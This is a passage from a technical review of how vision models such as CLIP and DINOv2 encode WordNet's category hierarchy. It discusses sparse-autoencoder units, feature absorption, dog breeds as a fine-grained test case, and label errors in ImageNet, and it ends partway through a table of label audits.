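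If a model needed category words to arrange classes as WordNet does, self-supervised models should lack that arrangement. Shang and colleagues found a right angle between parents and the steps from parent to child in both MAE and SigLIP, with the cosines of individual pairs spread symmetrically around zero. This doesn't help test whether the words are needed, because nested averages would give the same result in any model.

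Their comparison with language models is more useful. They measured how well the steps between photographs in a vision model match the steps between the photographs' captions in Llama3-8B, a language model. The average cosine was about 0.31 for the Large version of CLIP and almost the same for the Large version of DINO. A vision transformer evidently doesn't need captions to arrange photographs in a way that partly matches language, so the images themselves must contain much of that arrangement. But the test used photographs of everyday scenes, so it doesn't measure how well either model separates WordNet's categories. Studies of DINOv2, a later model in the same family, have looked for individual categories with sparse autoencoders.

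Training on one-hot labels can considerably change the arrangement of classes that a model learned from captions. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned the Base version of CLIP on ImageNet-1k for ten epochs. In the deep layers, the cosine between the steps before and after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.72, while the positions of individual images changed little by their measure. The theory of neural collapse predicts a change towards equal distances between classes and away from WordNet, but a lower cosine alone doesn't show the direction of the change.

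The effect of captions is clearest in CLIP's text encoder, which turns captions into vectors. Nguyen and colleagues counted violations among its vectors for category names. Before training, violations were common at every level of the tree, because the spellings of "husky" and "dog" don't show that the words are related. After training, violations were rare in both CLIP models the study examined. Even before training, the image encoder had only about half as many violations as its shuffled trees.

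Nguyen and colleagues attribute the text encoder's hierarchy to the images. Word co-occurrence, which Nava and Wyart studied, could also contribute, since real captions often contain several related words. Training on captions that each contain a single category word could separate the two influences, because it would remove the co-occurrence but keep the link to the photographs.

In their earlier paper on recovering concepts from images, Nguyen and colleagues report that, in image-text models, sibling classes cluster around their parent and the step from parent to child is at right angles to the parent. The clustering is the more informative finding, since unrelated classes would not be close to each other.

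CLIP and the related models that Nguyen and colleagues tested all learn from captions. Counting violations in supervised and self-supervised transformers of the same size, with the same shuffled trees and photographs, would compare the training methods directly. If a self-supervised model also came close to 3% violations, a model could learn the hierarchy in its image features without captions. If a classifier trained only on ImageNet-1k did worse than the self-supervised model, that would suggest that one-hot labels remove some of the hierarchy that the photographs supply.

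## Looking for WordNet categories with sparse autoencoders

If the class means of the dog breeds lie close together, the network groups the breeds, but it may not have a separate feature for "dog". A researcher can search for that feature more directly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If "dog" has its own direction in the network, an SAE may learn a unit that fires on every breed and nothing else. The researcher can then use WordNet to check whether the classes that activate the unit are exactly the dog breeds.

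### From a unit to a category

In its simplest form, an SAE computes its units' activations z and the rebuilt vector from a vector x as follows:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises the squared difference between x and the rebuilt x, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the activations. A larger λ leaves fewer units active. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one unit adds to the rebuilt x when it is active.

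To match a unit to WordNet, Olson and colleagues list the ImageNet-1k classes on which it fires and find their lowest common ancestor. They then compute two numbers:

height = average number of steps from the listed classes up to the category

coverage = number of listed classes / number of ImageNet-1k classes in the category

Height measures how general the category is, and coverage measures what fraction of its classes the unit fires on. Suppose a unit fires on the Pembroke and the Cardigan. Their lowest common ancestor is "corgi", so the height is 1 and the coverage is 2/2 = 1. If the unit also fires on the basenji, the common ancestor becomes "dog". The corgis are two steps below "dog" and the basenji is one, so the height is (2 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 1.7, and the coverage falls to 3/120, or 0.025.

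The table gives the coverage of some other imaginary units, with about 120 classes under "dog" and 160 under "carnivore".

| The unit fires on | Lowest common ancestor | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both corgis | Corgi | 1 |
| Every dog breed except the corgis | Dog | 0.98 |
| Every dog breed and the lion | Carnivore | 0.76 |
| Every dog breed and the trimaran | Whole | About 0.1 |

A nearly perfect dog detector can therefore score very badly because of one stray class. A unit that fires on only one class always has a coverage of 1. Olson and colleagues point out both problems and recommend reading height and coverage together. They do not define how many photographs of a class must activate a unit for the class to count, and a different threshold could change both numbers.

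### Whales and woodwinds in DINOv2

Olson and colleagues studied a 40-layer version of the self-supervised model DINOv2. They trained one SAE per layer on the class token's vectors for the ImageNet training images. Each SAE had 12,288 units, eight times the width of the network, and λ was 10. They also trained a linear classifier on each layer to see how well it could tell the 1,000 classes apart.

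In the early layers, the SAEs rebuilt the class token's vector almost perfectly with very few active units, and the classifiers were useless. Olson and colleagues conclude that the class token contains no information in these layers, which is plausible because the token starts out identical for every image. In later layers, the classifiers improved and the vectors became harder to rebuild.

At layer 24, most units that fired did so on either a single class or many unrelated ones. Unit 657 was an exception. It fired on seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, so its category must contain 7/0.119 ≈ 59 classes. The unit was specific to birds but missed 52 of the 59 classes.

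Units with high coverage became more common in later layers. At layer 36, 0.7% of the units (90) fired on more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. Their categories include whales, woodwind instruments, warships and elasmobranchs (sharks and rays).

Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers align more strongly with the taxonomy. This contradicts their results, in which the early layers contain no information and coverage increases with depth. The claim is probably a mistake, and they do not repeat it in their follow-up paper later that year.

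### Small categories and chance

A unit can fully cover a small category much more easily than a large one. ImageNet-1k has only two whales, the grey whale and the killer whale, so a unit covers "whale" completely if it fires on those two classes. To cover "dog", it has to fire on about 120. If a unit had an independent 5% chance of missing each class in its category, it would fully cover "whale" 90% of the time but "dog" only 0.2% of the time. Olson and colleagues do not report how many of the 90 units belong to large categories.

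Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 90 units. If the tree had 100 categories of two classes, a unit that fired on two random classes would match one of those categories with probability 100/499,500. Even if all 12,288 units did this, only two or three would have full coverage.

Visual resemblance is a more serious alternative explanation. The members of WordNet's smallest categories often look alike, so a unit that responds to large grey animals in the sea could cover "whale" while representing only that appearance. Woodwinds are a better test because a flute and a saxophone have quite different shapes, although a unit could still cover both by responding to the musicians who often appear in the photographs.

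The first paper had no baseline, but Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) added one in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They counted units with high coverage across all 40 layers and compared them with random directions and the network's original units.

| Vectors | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE units | 479 | 593 | 491,520 |
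| Random directions | 6 | 6 | 491,520 |
| Original units | 0 | 0 | 61,440 |

SAE units reach high coverage about 80 times as often as random directions. The 479 units probably exclude those that fire on a single class, since these were common at layer 24, but the paper does not specify this. The comparison also does not match the random directions to the SAE units by the number of classes they fire on. A fairer baseline would keep each unit's list of classes and shuffle the class names on the WordNet tree.

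The second column of the table gives some evidence about larger categories. The 114 SAE units with coverage above 0.75 but not above 0.99 must belong to categories of at least five classes, because missing one class out of four already lowers the coverage to 0.75. None of the random directions falls in this range. So a tiny fraction of the SAE units cover nearly all of a category larger than a pair.

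### How absorption hides a category

DINOv2 may have many general categories despite the scarcity of such units. An SAE can fail to learn a unit for "dog" even if the network has a dog direction, because combining general and specific features lowers the penalty on activations.

Suppose the network represents a husky as the sum of a "dog" direction and a "husky" direction, which are at right angles and both have length 1. An SAE could use a separate unit for each direction, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It could also reconstruct the husky equally well with a single unit that points halfway between the two directions and has an activation of √2, or about 1.41. With λ = 10, using the single unit lowers the penalty from 20 to 14.1. The penalty therefore favors leaving the dog unit inactive on huskies.

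This is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in language models in 2024. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises Chanin and colleagues' main example, a unit for words starting with S that failed to fire on particular S-words. The problem got worse as the number of SAE units increased. The SAEs of Olson and colleagues have about 12 units per ImageNet-1k class, so they have plenty of room for combined units.

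If 40 of the 120 breeds had combined units, the dog unit would fire only on the other 80, and its coverage would be 0.67. If all 120 had combined units, there would be no dog unit, and a search by coverage would find 120 single-class units. The network's representations of the breeds would still share a dog component. A researcher could find it by comparing the directions of the combined units, since any two would have a cosine of 0.5.

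Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which an SAE represents a whole family by its parent and drops the children. They calculate when this is worthwhile if the penalty is λ for every active unit, whatever its activation. Suppose k children are present at once, and let α be the size of the part that distinguishes each child from the parent. A separate unit for each child costs λk. The parent unit alone costs λ, plus an error of α²k for the lost details. The parent is therefore cheaper if

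λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

If only one child category is present, the loss is λ with a husky unit and λ + α² with a dog unit, so the dog unit never gives a lower loss. Most ImageNet photographs of dogs show one breed. With enough units available, an SAE trained on them should therefore learn breed units rather than a single dog unit, so it is more likely to lack a unit for the general category than for the specific ones.

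Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on SAEs for the language model Pythia-160M by comparing SAE directions with those for WordNet parents and children. This approach does not require a parent unit to fire on every child. They measured how much better the SAE directions matched the parent than the children, and correlated this difference with the theory's threshold, controlling for family size. On families they had not used to choose the measure, the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings of the children gave a result as strong. An earlier, preregistered measure depended mainly on family size, much as coverage does.

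### Hierarchies built from the units themselves

Several research groups have designed SAEs meant to learn general and specific concepts together. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They trained the SAEs on vectors from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a model that processes both text and images, using captioned photographs from the web instead of ImageNet. Each SAE had about 6,100 units.

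Most of these SAEs do not specify which unit is the parent of which, so Grandien and colleagues inferred this from the units' activations. They made unit A the parent of unit B if at least 90% of B's total activation fell on images where A was also active. They then removed small isolated groups, units with too many children, and links that skipped a level. The table shows the resulting hierarchies, averaged over three training runs.

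| SAE type | How it differs from an ordinary SAE | Units in hierarchy, CLIP | Of these, below level 2 | Units in hierarchy, DINOv2 | Of these, below level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | Keeps only the 64 most active units | 2,120 | 80 | 833 | 102 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | Has to rebuild the input with 64 active units, with 128, and so on | 3,341 | 1,147 | 1,976 | 315 |
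| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | Has to rebuild the input with its first 96 units, its first 288, and so on | 1,012 | 2 | 428 | 0 |
| EWG-SAE | Penalises activity differently in fixed groups of units | 974 | 3 | 465 | 1 |
| H-SAE | Gives each of 361 general units 16 specific ones | 6,137 | 0 | 6,137 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | Adds units one at a time to explain what is still missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies have little below their second level, whereas WordNet's path from dog to entity has 13 steps. MP-SAE produced no hierarchy for CLIP or DINOv2, probably because similar units rarely fire together when each new unit fits what the previous ones left over.

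Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements for a good hierarchy. People should be able to understand each unit. A child should be more specific than its parent, and siblings should resemble each other. Whenever a child is active, its parent should be active too, and on average at least as strongly. An active parent should usually have an active child, and the two activations should rise and fall together.

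The ordinary TopK SAE already did well on specificity and sibling similarity, so its units include usable general and specific concepts. But its parents rarely had an active child, and the strengths of parent and child activations were inconsistent. Grandien and colleagues distinguish hard absorption, where the child fires but the parent doesn't, from soft absorption, where both fire but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. In every type of SAE that produced a hierarchy, many groups of parents and children had negatively correlated activations, which indicates soft absorption. The Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but not soft absorption.

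The 90% rule misses much of the hard absorption. If the dog unit is silent on most huskies, the rule does not link the husky unit to it, so the statistics leave out the pair. The rule can also create false links. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that joint firing is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation, because a unit that fires very often will fire alongside many unrelated units. In one example, a unit had three apparent children, but one represented an unrelated concept and fired where the parent's activation was weak and spurious.

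The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity produced the deepest hierarchies, but their depth may be misleading. On CLIP, about 1,700 of the SAE's 3,341 linked units were close to duplicates: of the images on which either the unit or its nearest sibling fired, both fired on more than half. Units also became clearly more specific from the first level to the second but not much more specific below that, so a chain of five units may contain only two levels of meaning.

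H-SAE has the opposite problem. Its built-in structure makes parents and children fire together, but the children often don't match any recognisable concept. For example, a general unit for living rooms and kitchens had children with no clear connection to either.

Some of the links make sense but would not match WordNet. One hierarchy placed roosters, hens and eggs under "chicken", and angels under "birds". Another placed swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", presumably because CLIP learned from captions in which the two share a word. Grandien and colleagues accept any relation between a general concept and a more specific one, such as tennis and a tennis racket. WordNet's hypernym links only connect a thing to a broader kind of thing, and an egg is not a kind of chicken. A low match with WordNet would therefore not always mean that the SAE is at fault.

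### Checking the measures on ImageNet-1k

Grandien and colleagues used ImageNet-1k to check their measures, not to score the SAEs. They treated each class or category as a unit that fires on exactly its own photographs, and computed the measures for the known tree. Children were more specific than their parents in 94% of links, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. Grandien and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the measures work.

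The first result is weaker than it looks, because they measure specificity by how similar the photographs in a group are to each other. Let w be the average similarity of two photographs from the same class, and b that of two photographs from different classes. In a group of n equally large classes, two random photographs come from the same class with a probability of 1/n, so their average similarity is

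b + (w − b)/n

Since w is normally larger than b, the average similarity rises as n falls. A child category has fewer classes than its parent, so it will usually count as more specific even if its classes are unrelated. A shuffled tree should therefore also score close to 100%, but Grandien and colleagues did not test one.

The sibling similarity of 0.86 also needs to be compared with the similarity of unrelated ImageNet-1k classes in the same model. The average similarity among the units of the TopK SAE is 0.61 on CLIP but only 0.03 on DINOv2, so 0.86 would be far more impressive on DINOv2.

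A more direct test would apply Olson and colleagues' coverage measure to the six types of SAE, with shuffled trees as a control. If the Matryoshka SAEs recovered more large categories than the ordinary SAE from the same vectors, absorption would be a likely reason for the ordinary SAE's failure, since the network would be unchanged.

### Which concepts DINOv2 uses to classify

Matching units to classes can also misrepresent what a unit does. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 units on the Base version of DINOv2, using 1.4 million ImageNet-1k images. At most eight units could be active for each patch or special token. To make the units more reproducible, they required each unit's direction to be a weighted average of vectors that DINOv2 produces.

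They then trained a linear classifier on DINOv2 and calculated how much each unit contributes to each class. The contribution is the unit's average activation times the dot product of its direction with the class vector. Classification used a wider range of units than either finding the outlines of objects or estimating depth.

For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important units fired on the patches around the animal but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. The units stop firing when the researchers remove the animal from the picture, so they are not ordinary background detectors. Listing the classes a unit fires on can't show whether it detects cats or the area around them, since both kinds of unit fire on photographs of cats. Elsewhere concepts may also partly explain why Vilas and colleagues could read an object's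 class from background patches, but not why this sometimes still worked after the object's patches were removed.

Only one of the 32,000 units fired exclusively on the class token, and it fired on every image, so it cannot distinguish one class from another. The units that represent the photograph's content in the class token must therefore also fire on patches or other tokens.

Fel and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.28 between how often units fire together and how similar their directions are. A hierarchy built from joint firing, like that of Grandien and colleagues, could therefore differ considerably from one built from directions. Absorption may contribute to the low correlation, because it stops related units from firing together while leaving their directions similar.

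### Categories as regions

SAEs rely on the hypothesis that concepts are directions, but Fel and colleagues doubt that this hypothesis fully describes DINOv2. Many units' directions were more similar to each other than random directions would be, and some pairs, such as the units for white and black shirts, were almost exactly opposite.

Their alternative is the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, named after a way of adding shapes in geometry. In this account, a vector is the sum of a few mixtures, each made from its own set of typical points, or archetypes. One set might contain animals, another colours and a third textures. A patch of a brown rabbit would be close to "rabbit" in the first set, "brown" in the second and "fluffy" in the third. The weights within each set are non-negative and add up to 1:

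x = (mixture of animals) + (mixture of colours) + (mixture of textures)

The possible mixtures of three archetypes fill a triangle, and more archetypes give a shape with more corners. A concept is a point or a region in such a shape, and moving further in one direction eventually leads out of it. Attention naturally produces this kind of structure because each head computes a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the results of its heads.

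Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Straight lines between two patch vectors soon left the area where real vectors lie, while paths through neighbouring vectors stayed inside it. Mixtures of ten archetypes per image also rebuilt the patches at least as well as the SAE did. That comparison is slightly uneven, because the archetypes come from the image being rebuilt, whereas the SAE uses the same units for all images.

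If the hypothesis is right, "dog" could be a region with the breeds spread across it. An SAE unit fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a region at the edge of a shape but not one surrounded by other regions. Several units might then each fire on only some of the dogs, so each would have low coverage even though the category is well defined.

Finding the regions would be difficult. Fel and colleagues show that different sets of shapes can add up to the same total, so the vectors from one layer do not determine which shapes the network used. They suggest also using attention weights and earlier layers. They did not compare their archetypes with WordNet. Showing that no other class falls inside the dog region would not be enough, because an arbitrary group of classes would also pass that test, as with the simplices in Gemma-2B. A better test would again leave out one breed,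 but check whether it is closer to the region spanned by the other dogs than to regions spanned by random groups of the same size, instead of comparing its distances to the groups' means.

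## Dog breeds as a fine-grained test

In 2012, the organisers of the ImageNet competition replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, as Russakovsky and colleagues explain. PASCAL VOC, the older competition that inspired theirs, had a single class for all dogs. ImageNet-1k has twice as many kinds of dog as bird. The breeds can therefore show whether a network's arrangement of classes has any structure within the category "dog".

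### Why some sources count 120 breeds

Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 dog breeds. The class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* has only 118 domestic dogs, numbered from 151 (Chihuahua) to 268 (Mexican hairless). The next seven classes are the timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf, coyote, dingo, dhole and African hunting dog. In WordNet, all seven are under "canine" but outside "dog".

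At least two of the 120 "breeds" must therefore be wild canines. One is the African hunting dog, which belongs to a different genus from domestic dogs. It appears among the guesses on a results page by ISI, a University of Tokyo team, for a 2012 competition side task that used only the 120 dog classes.

For that task, Russakovsky and colleagues cite Stanford Dogs, which Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues introduced in 2011 in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*. It has 20,580 photographs in 120 classes, all downloaded from ImageNet. Khosla and colleagues left out categories that mix breeds, such as "puppy", removed duplicates and blurry or heavily obscured pictures, and compared every photograph with pictures of the breed on Wikipedia. Stanford Dogs is therefore a convenient source of cleaner class means, but it is not independent, because a network trained on ImageNet-1k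 may already have seen many of the same photographs.

For most calculations, the difference between 118 and 120 dog classes is negligible. Two breeds whose closest common ancestor is "dog" are 6.9 bits apart either way. The difference matters more for an SAE unit's coverage. If a unit fires on all 118 domestic dogs and the African hunting dog, its category is "canine", which has about 130 classes, so its coverage is about 0.92 instead of 1.

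### Many classes with one body plan

All 118 classes have the same basic anatomy and differ in coat, ears, muzzle, size and proportions. Fur, legs or a snout can distinguish a dog from a boat, but not one breed from another. Khosla and colleagues note that the basset hound and the bloodhound have similar faces but different colours, while the Japanese spaniel and the papillon have similar colours but different faces.

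Some breeds differ in little more than one feature. *Genome sequencing of 2000 canids by the Dog10K consortium advances the understanding* (Meadows, Kidd and colleagues, 2023) notes that breeders often define scent hounds by a single trait such as colour or height. ImageNet-1k has several such hounds, including the redbone, the bluetick and the black-and-tan coonhound, whose names describe their coats.

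The photographs vary more than the dogs' anatomy does. Khosla and colleagues found that dogs of a single breed differed in age, pose and even colour, and that some had clipped fur or wore clothes. Many of the pictures also include people and indoor settings, so the backgrounds vary more than in photographs of wild animals. Two photographs of one breed can therefore differ more than typical photographs of two breeds, so comparing breeds requires averaging over many images.

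### Shared attributes or separate directions

A network could represent the breeds in two quite different ways. In both, the vector of a breed is a sum:

breed = dog + attributes + remainder

In the shared-attribute account, many breeds share directions for properties such as long fur, floppy ears or a short muzzle, and little of each breed's representation is left over. In the separate-direction account, breeds have no attribute directions in common, and each has a large remainder of its own, orthogonal to all the others. Both accounts include a "dog" component, so finding one does not help decide between them.

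ImageNet-1k happens to contain pairs of classes that would. It has toy, miniature and standard poodles, and miniature, standard and giant schnauzers. A researcher can therefore compare two differences:

toy poodle − standard poodle

miniature schnauzer − giant schnauzer

If the network has a reusable direction for small size, both differences contain it and should point in similar directions. If this direction accounts for half the squared length of each difference and the rest is unrelated, the cosine between the two differences is 0.5.

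If the breeds have separate directions and equally long vectors, every pair of breeds has the same dot product. For four different breeds a, b, c and d,

(a − b) · (c − d) = a·c − a·d − b·c + b·d = 0

because the four terms are equal and cancel. The same holds under neural collapse. A cosine of 0.5, or even 0.2, would be far above the 0.036 typical of random directions in 768 dimensions.

This comparison avoids several of the problems with the right-angle test. The "dog" component cancels out of both differences, so the researcher doesn't have to construct a parent from its own children. The choice of origin also doesn't affect the result. But a positive cosine could still come from something other than the animals' size, such as the setting, since toy breeds may appear more often on sofas and laps. A photograph also doesn't show size directly, because the photographer can stand closer to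 a small dog.

A second attribute would make the test more convincing. Norwich and Norfolk terriers differ mainly in their ears, which stand up in the Norwich and fold over in the Norfolk. The step from Norwich to Norfolk should then resemble the step from the average of other breeds with upright ears to the average of those with floppy ears.

To extend the test to all the breeds, a researcher could list perhaps ten visible attributes for each, estimate a direction for every attribute from 117 breeds, and predict the vector of the breed left out. This prediction should be clearly better than the mean of the other 117 vectors if the shared-attribute account is right, whereas the attributes can't help under the separate-direction account. Shuffling the attribute lists among the breeds would show how much improvement to expect by chance.

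How the variation among the breeds is spread across directions is less decisive. Around their mean, 118 vectors can vary in at most 117 directions. If each breed had its own separate direction, all equally strong, each of the 117 would account for 0.85% of the variation. If ten equally strong attributes accounted for 80% of the variation, ten directions would each account for about 8%. But a few tight clusters, such as one of terriers and one of hounds, would also concentrate the variation in a few directions, even without any reusable attributes.

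### Dog detectors in InceptionV1

The best-known evidence for reusable dog features comes from InceptionV1, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined its individual units and the weights between them. They found floppy-ear detectors in the later layers and could trace how the network assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

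Olah and colleagues describe one group of dog-head units in detail. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast. The next units receive input from both pathways and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. This surprised them, because a network could also detect dogs from eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement.

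Their evidence for such units includes images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible and the photographs that activate it most. The weights show which earlier units contribute to its activation. Together these are stronger evidence than the photographs alone, because they test what causes the unit to fire and how the network computes that activation.

A dog-head detector that works for many breeds and a floppy-ear detector both fit the shared-attribute account better than the separate-direction account. But Olah and colleagues studied intermediate layers, and a network can compute a breed from shared ears, coats and muzzles and still give each breed its own perpendicular class vector in the classification layer. The poodle and schnauzer comparison could therefore give a clearly positive cosine in the middle of a network and one near zero in the classification layer. The comparison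 has to be run layer by layer, and separately in vision transformers, whose attention layers might combine the parts of a head differently.

Dog features in InceptionV1 can also be misleading. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars from wheels below windows. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. They explain this as superposition, which works here because dogs and cars rarely appear together and later layers can still tell them apart. Overlap between dog and car vectors in that layer would therefore not mean that the network treats dogs and cars as similar.

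Shared attributes also create a problem for matching SAE units to WordNet. Suppose a unit fires on 40 floppy-eared breeds from different branches below "dog". Their lowest common ancestor is "dog", so the unit's coverage is 40/118, or 0.34. This low score makes it look like a poor dog detector, even though it may detect floppy ears perfectly.

### Grouping by use, ancestry and looks

WordNet groups most breeds by the purpose people bred them for. Directly below "dog" are "hunting dog", "working dog" and "toy dog", alongside smaller categories such as corgi, poodle and spitz that don't refer to a purpose. The class list follows the order of WordNet's numbering, so breeds from the same group mostly appear together. Eight toy dogs come first, followed by the hunting dogs (about 20 hounds, 26 terriers and 17 gun dogs) and 29 working dogs (herding, guard and sled dogs). The last 18 breeds belong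 mostly to the smaller categories.

A dog's traditional use is often hard to see in a photograph. The category "hunting dog" includes both the Irish wolfhound, one of the tallest breeds, and the tiny Yorkshire terrier. The Maltese has the same long, silky coat as the Yorkshire terrier, but WordNet lists it under "toy dog". By information distance, the Yorkshire terrier is therefore 6.0 bits from the wolfhound and 6.9 bits from the Maltese. Few people would call it a mistake for a network to put the Yorkshire terrier closer to the Maltese, even though this contradicts WordNet.

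Ancestry gives a different set of groups. Parker, Dreger and colleagues (2017), in *Genomic Analyses Reveal the Influence of Geographic Origin, Migration, and Hybridization*, compared about 150,000 positions in the genomes of 1,346 dogs from 161 breeds. They built a family tree from the genetic distances, then rebuilt it from 100 resampled versions of the data to see which branches were stable. Of the 161 breeds, 150 fell into 23 groups that appeared in more than half of the trees.

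Some of these groups resemble WordNet's, such as the terriers, the retrievers and the scent hounds. Parker and colleagues suggest that people first separated dogs by function long ago and only recently bred them for particular looks. But they also found strong evidence of crossing between groups in 117 breeds, so a strict tree can't fully describe the ancestry of dogs either. Meadows and colleagues later extended the comparison to 292 breeds and found 25 major groups. Members of a group share one or more of occupation, physical traits and region of origin.

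The table lists five breeds whose grouping depends on whether they are sorted by use, ancestry or looks. The Lhasa's genetic neighbours come from *Genome-wide analysis of the diversity and ancestry of Korean dogs*, and those of the other four breeds come from Parker and colleagues. The last column is a rough judgement, which a researcher would want to replace with similarity ratings from many people.

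| Breed | WordNet groups it with | Genetically close to | Looks most like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston terrier | Airedale and other terriers | French bulldog, boxer | French bulldog |
| Lhasa | Scottish terrier and other terriers | Shih-Tzu | Shih-Tzu |
| Whippet | Saluki and other hounds | Borzoi, Old English sheepdog | Saluki |
| Ibizan hound | Whippet and other hounds | Komondor, kuvasz | Whippet |
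| Samoyed | Chow, keeshond | No breed with confidence | Chow, keeshond |

For the Boston terrier and the Lhasa, ancestry and looks agree but conflict with WordNet. If a network's vector for the Boston terrier is closer to its vector for the French bulldog than to the one for the Airedale, the vectors reflect appearance rather than WordNet's category. The whippet, the Ibizan hound and the Samoyed are less useful because WordNet and looks agree on them. If a network places the whippet near the saluki, that could reflect either one. Genetic distances can still serve as a comparison because they are real relations among the same classes, but a network can learn them from photographs only if they show in a dog's appearance.

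Classifiers' mistakes are ambiguous in the same way. The first 22 photographs on ISI's page are all of Italian greyhounds, and the classifier got four of them right. Eight of its 18 wrong guesses were other hounds, and whippet was the most common. Random guessing would have produced about three hounds. WordNet puts both breeds among the hounds, but a whippet also looks like a larger Italian greyhound.

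Breed names can add to the confusion in models trained on captions. Of the 26 classes in the terrier part of the list, 22 have "terrier" in at least one of their names. CLIP may therefore place the Boston terrier near other terriers because their captions share a word. A classifier trained on one-hot labels is trained without the names, so comparing the two kinds of model on the Boston terrier and the French bulldog would help separate the effect of names from that of appearance.

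### Why an overall correlation hides the breeds

The 118 breeds form 118 × 117 / 2 = 6,903 pairs with each other, or 1.4% of the 499,500 pairs of classes. They form another 118 × 882 = 104,076 pairs (20.8%) with other classes.

The effect on a rank correlation is even smaller than 1.4% suggests. Suppose a network ranks all the pairs exactly as WordNet does, and ignore ties for simplicity. Let the dog pairs be the n closest of all N pairs, and shuffle their order at random. The expected Spearman coefficient is then

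ρ ≈ 1 − (n/N)³ = 1 − (6,903/499,500)³ ≈ 0.999997

If the dog pairs were all adjacent in the ranking, reversing their order, so that the most similar breeds become the most distant, would lower the coefficient only to 0.999995. The real pairs are not all adjacent, so shuffling them can lower the coefficient further, but even if they were spread evenly over the whole ranking, the expected coefficient would be 0.986. A network can therefore match WordNet almost perfectly overall even if its arrangement of breeds is meaningless.

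Pairs of a dog and a non-dog class affect the coefficient far more, but they contain little information about the breeds. The distances from the trimaran to the 118 dogs, for example, mostly repeat one comparison 118 times. If the network keeps dogs together and puts them in roughly the right place among the animals, most of the 104,076 pairs will be in about the right order. The large number of breeds therefore makes the overall coefficient depend heavily on the position of "dog" but very little on the order within it.

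A separate correlation for the 6,903 dog pairs avoids this problem, but many of these pairs are tied. Judging by the groups in the class list, roughly two thirds have "dog" as their most specific common ancestor, so measures based on that ancestor give them all the same distance. The correlation therefore depends heavily on whether the network separates hunting dogs from working dogs, and less on whether it puts the two corgis together. Separate figures for smaller groups, such as terriers and hounds, would show where any agreement comes from.

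Small distances are also harder to measure. With only 50 validation photographs per class, chance differences may affect the distance between two similar terriers much more than the distance between a dog and a boat. Wrong breed labels also affect small distances most. A researcher can estimate the effect of chance by splitting each breed's photographs in half, computing the table of distances from each half, and correlating the two tables. If the two tables correlate only weakly, a weak correlation with WordNet is little evidence about the network.

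If the tables agree, the researcher can compare the network's distances with all three groupings at once. The baseline is a model that predicts the distances from visual similarity alone. Adding WordNet distance to that model shows whether a breed's use explains anything more. A classifier trained only on photographs and one-hot labels gives little reason to expect a large improvement, except where use affects the picture itself, for example if sled dogs appear in snow.

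## How label errors change the measured geometry

A class mean is an average over the photographs labeled as that class, so wrong labels shift it. About 12% of the labels in the ImageNet-1k validation set are wrong, according to an audit from August 2026. Many of the errors are between close relatives, such as two members of the weasel family, and these errors can make a network look more hierarchical than it is.

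### How the labels went wrong

The paid workers who voted on ImageNet's photographs judged one proposed label at a time. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the workers saw a definition and a link to Wikipedia but no alternative labels. A "yes" therefore meant only that the label seemed plausible on its own. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, show a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car", which both look reasonable until compared with the better class.

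Some errors began before labeling, with the web search for photographs. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, found that 92% of the validation images for "kit fox", a particular species, show young foxes of other species, because "kit" is also a word for a young fox. About half of the "leaf beetle" images show other beetles sitting on leaves, many of them ladybugs, which have their own class. The photographer's description could be wrong, and workers with no special knowledge of animals could then confirm it.

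The procedure also gave every photograph a single label, even if it showed objects from several classes.

### What the audits found

Four groups have each estimated how many validation labels are wrong: Beyer and colleagues; Luccioni and Rolnick; Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*; and Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

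| Audit | Images people checked | Who checked them | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 | Five paid raters per task | 10% of the images that kept any label |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | Five paid workers per image | At least 5.8% of all 50,000 |
| Luccioni and Rolnick | 13,450, all of wild animals | 20 wildlife experts | 12.3% |
| Volkov and colleagues | All 50,000 | Seven trained annotators | About 12% |

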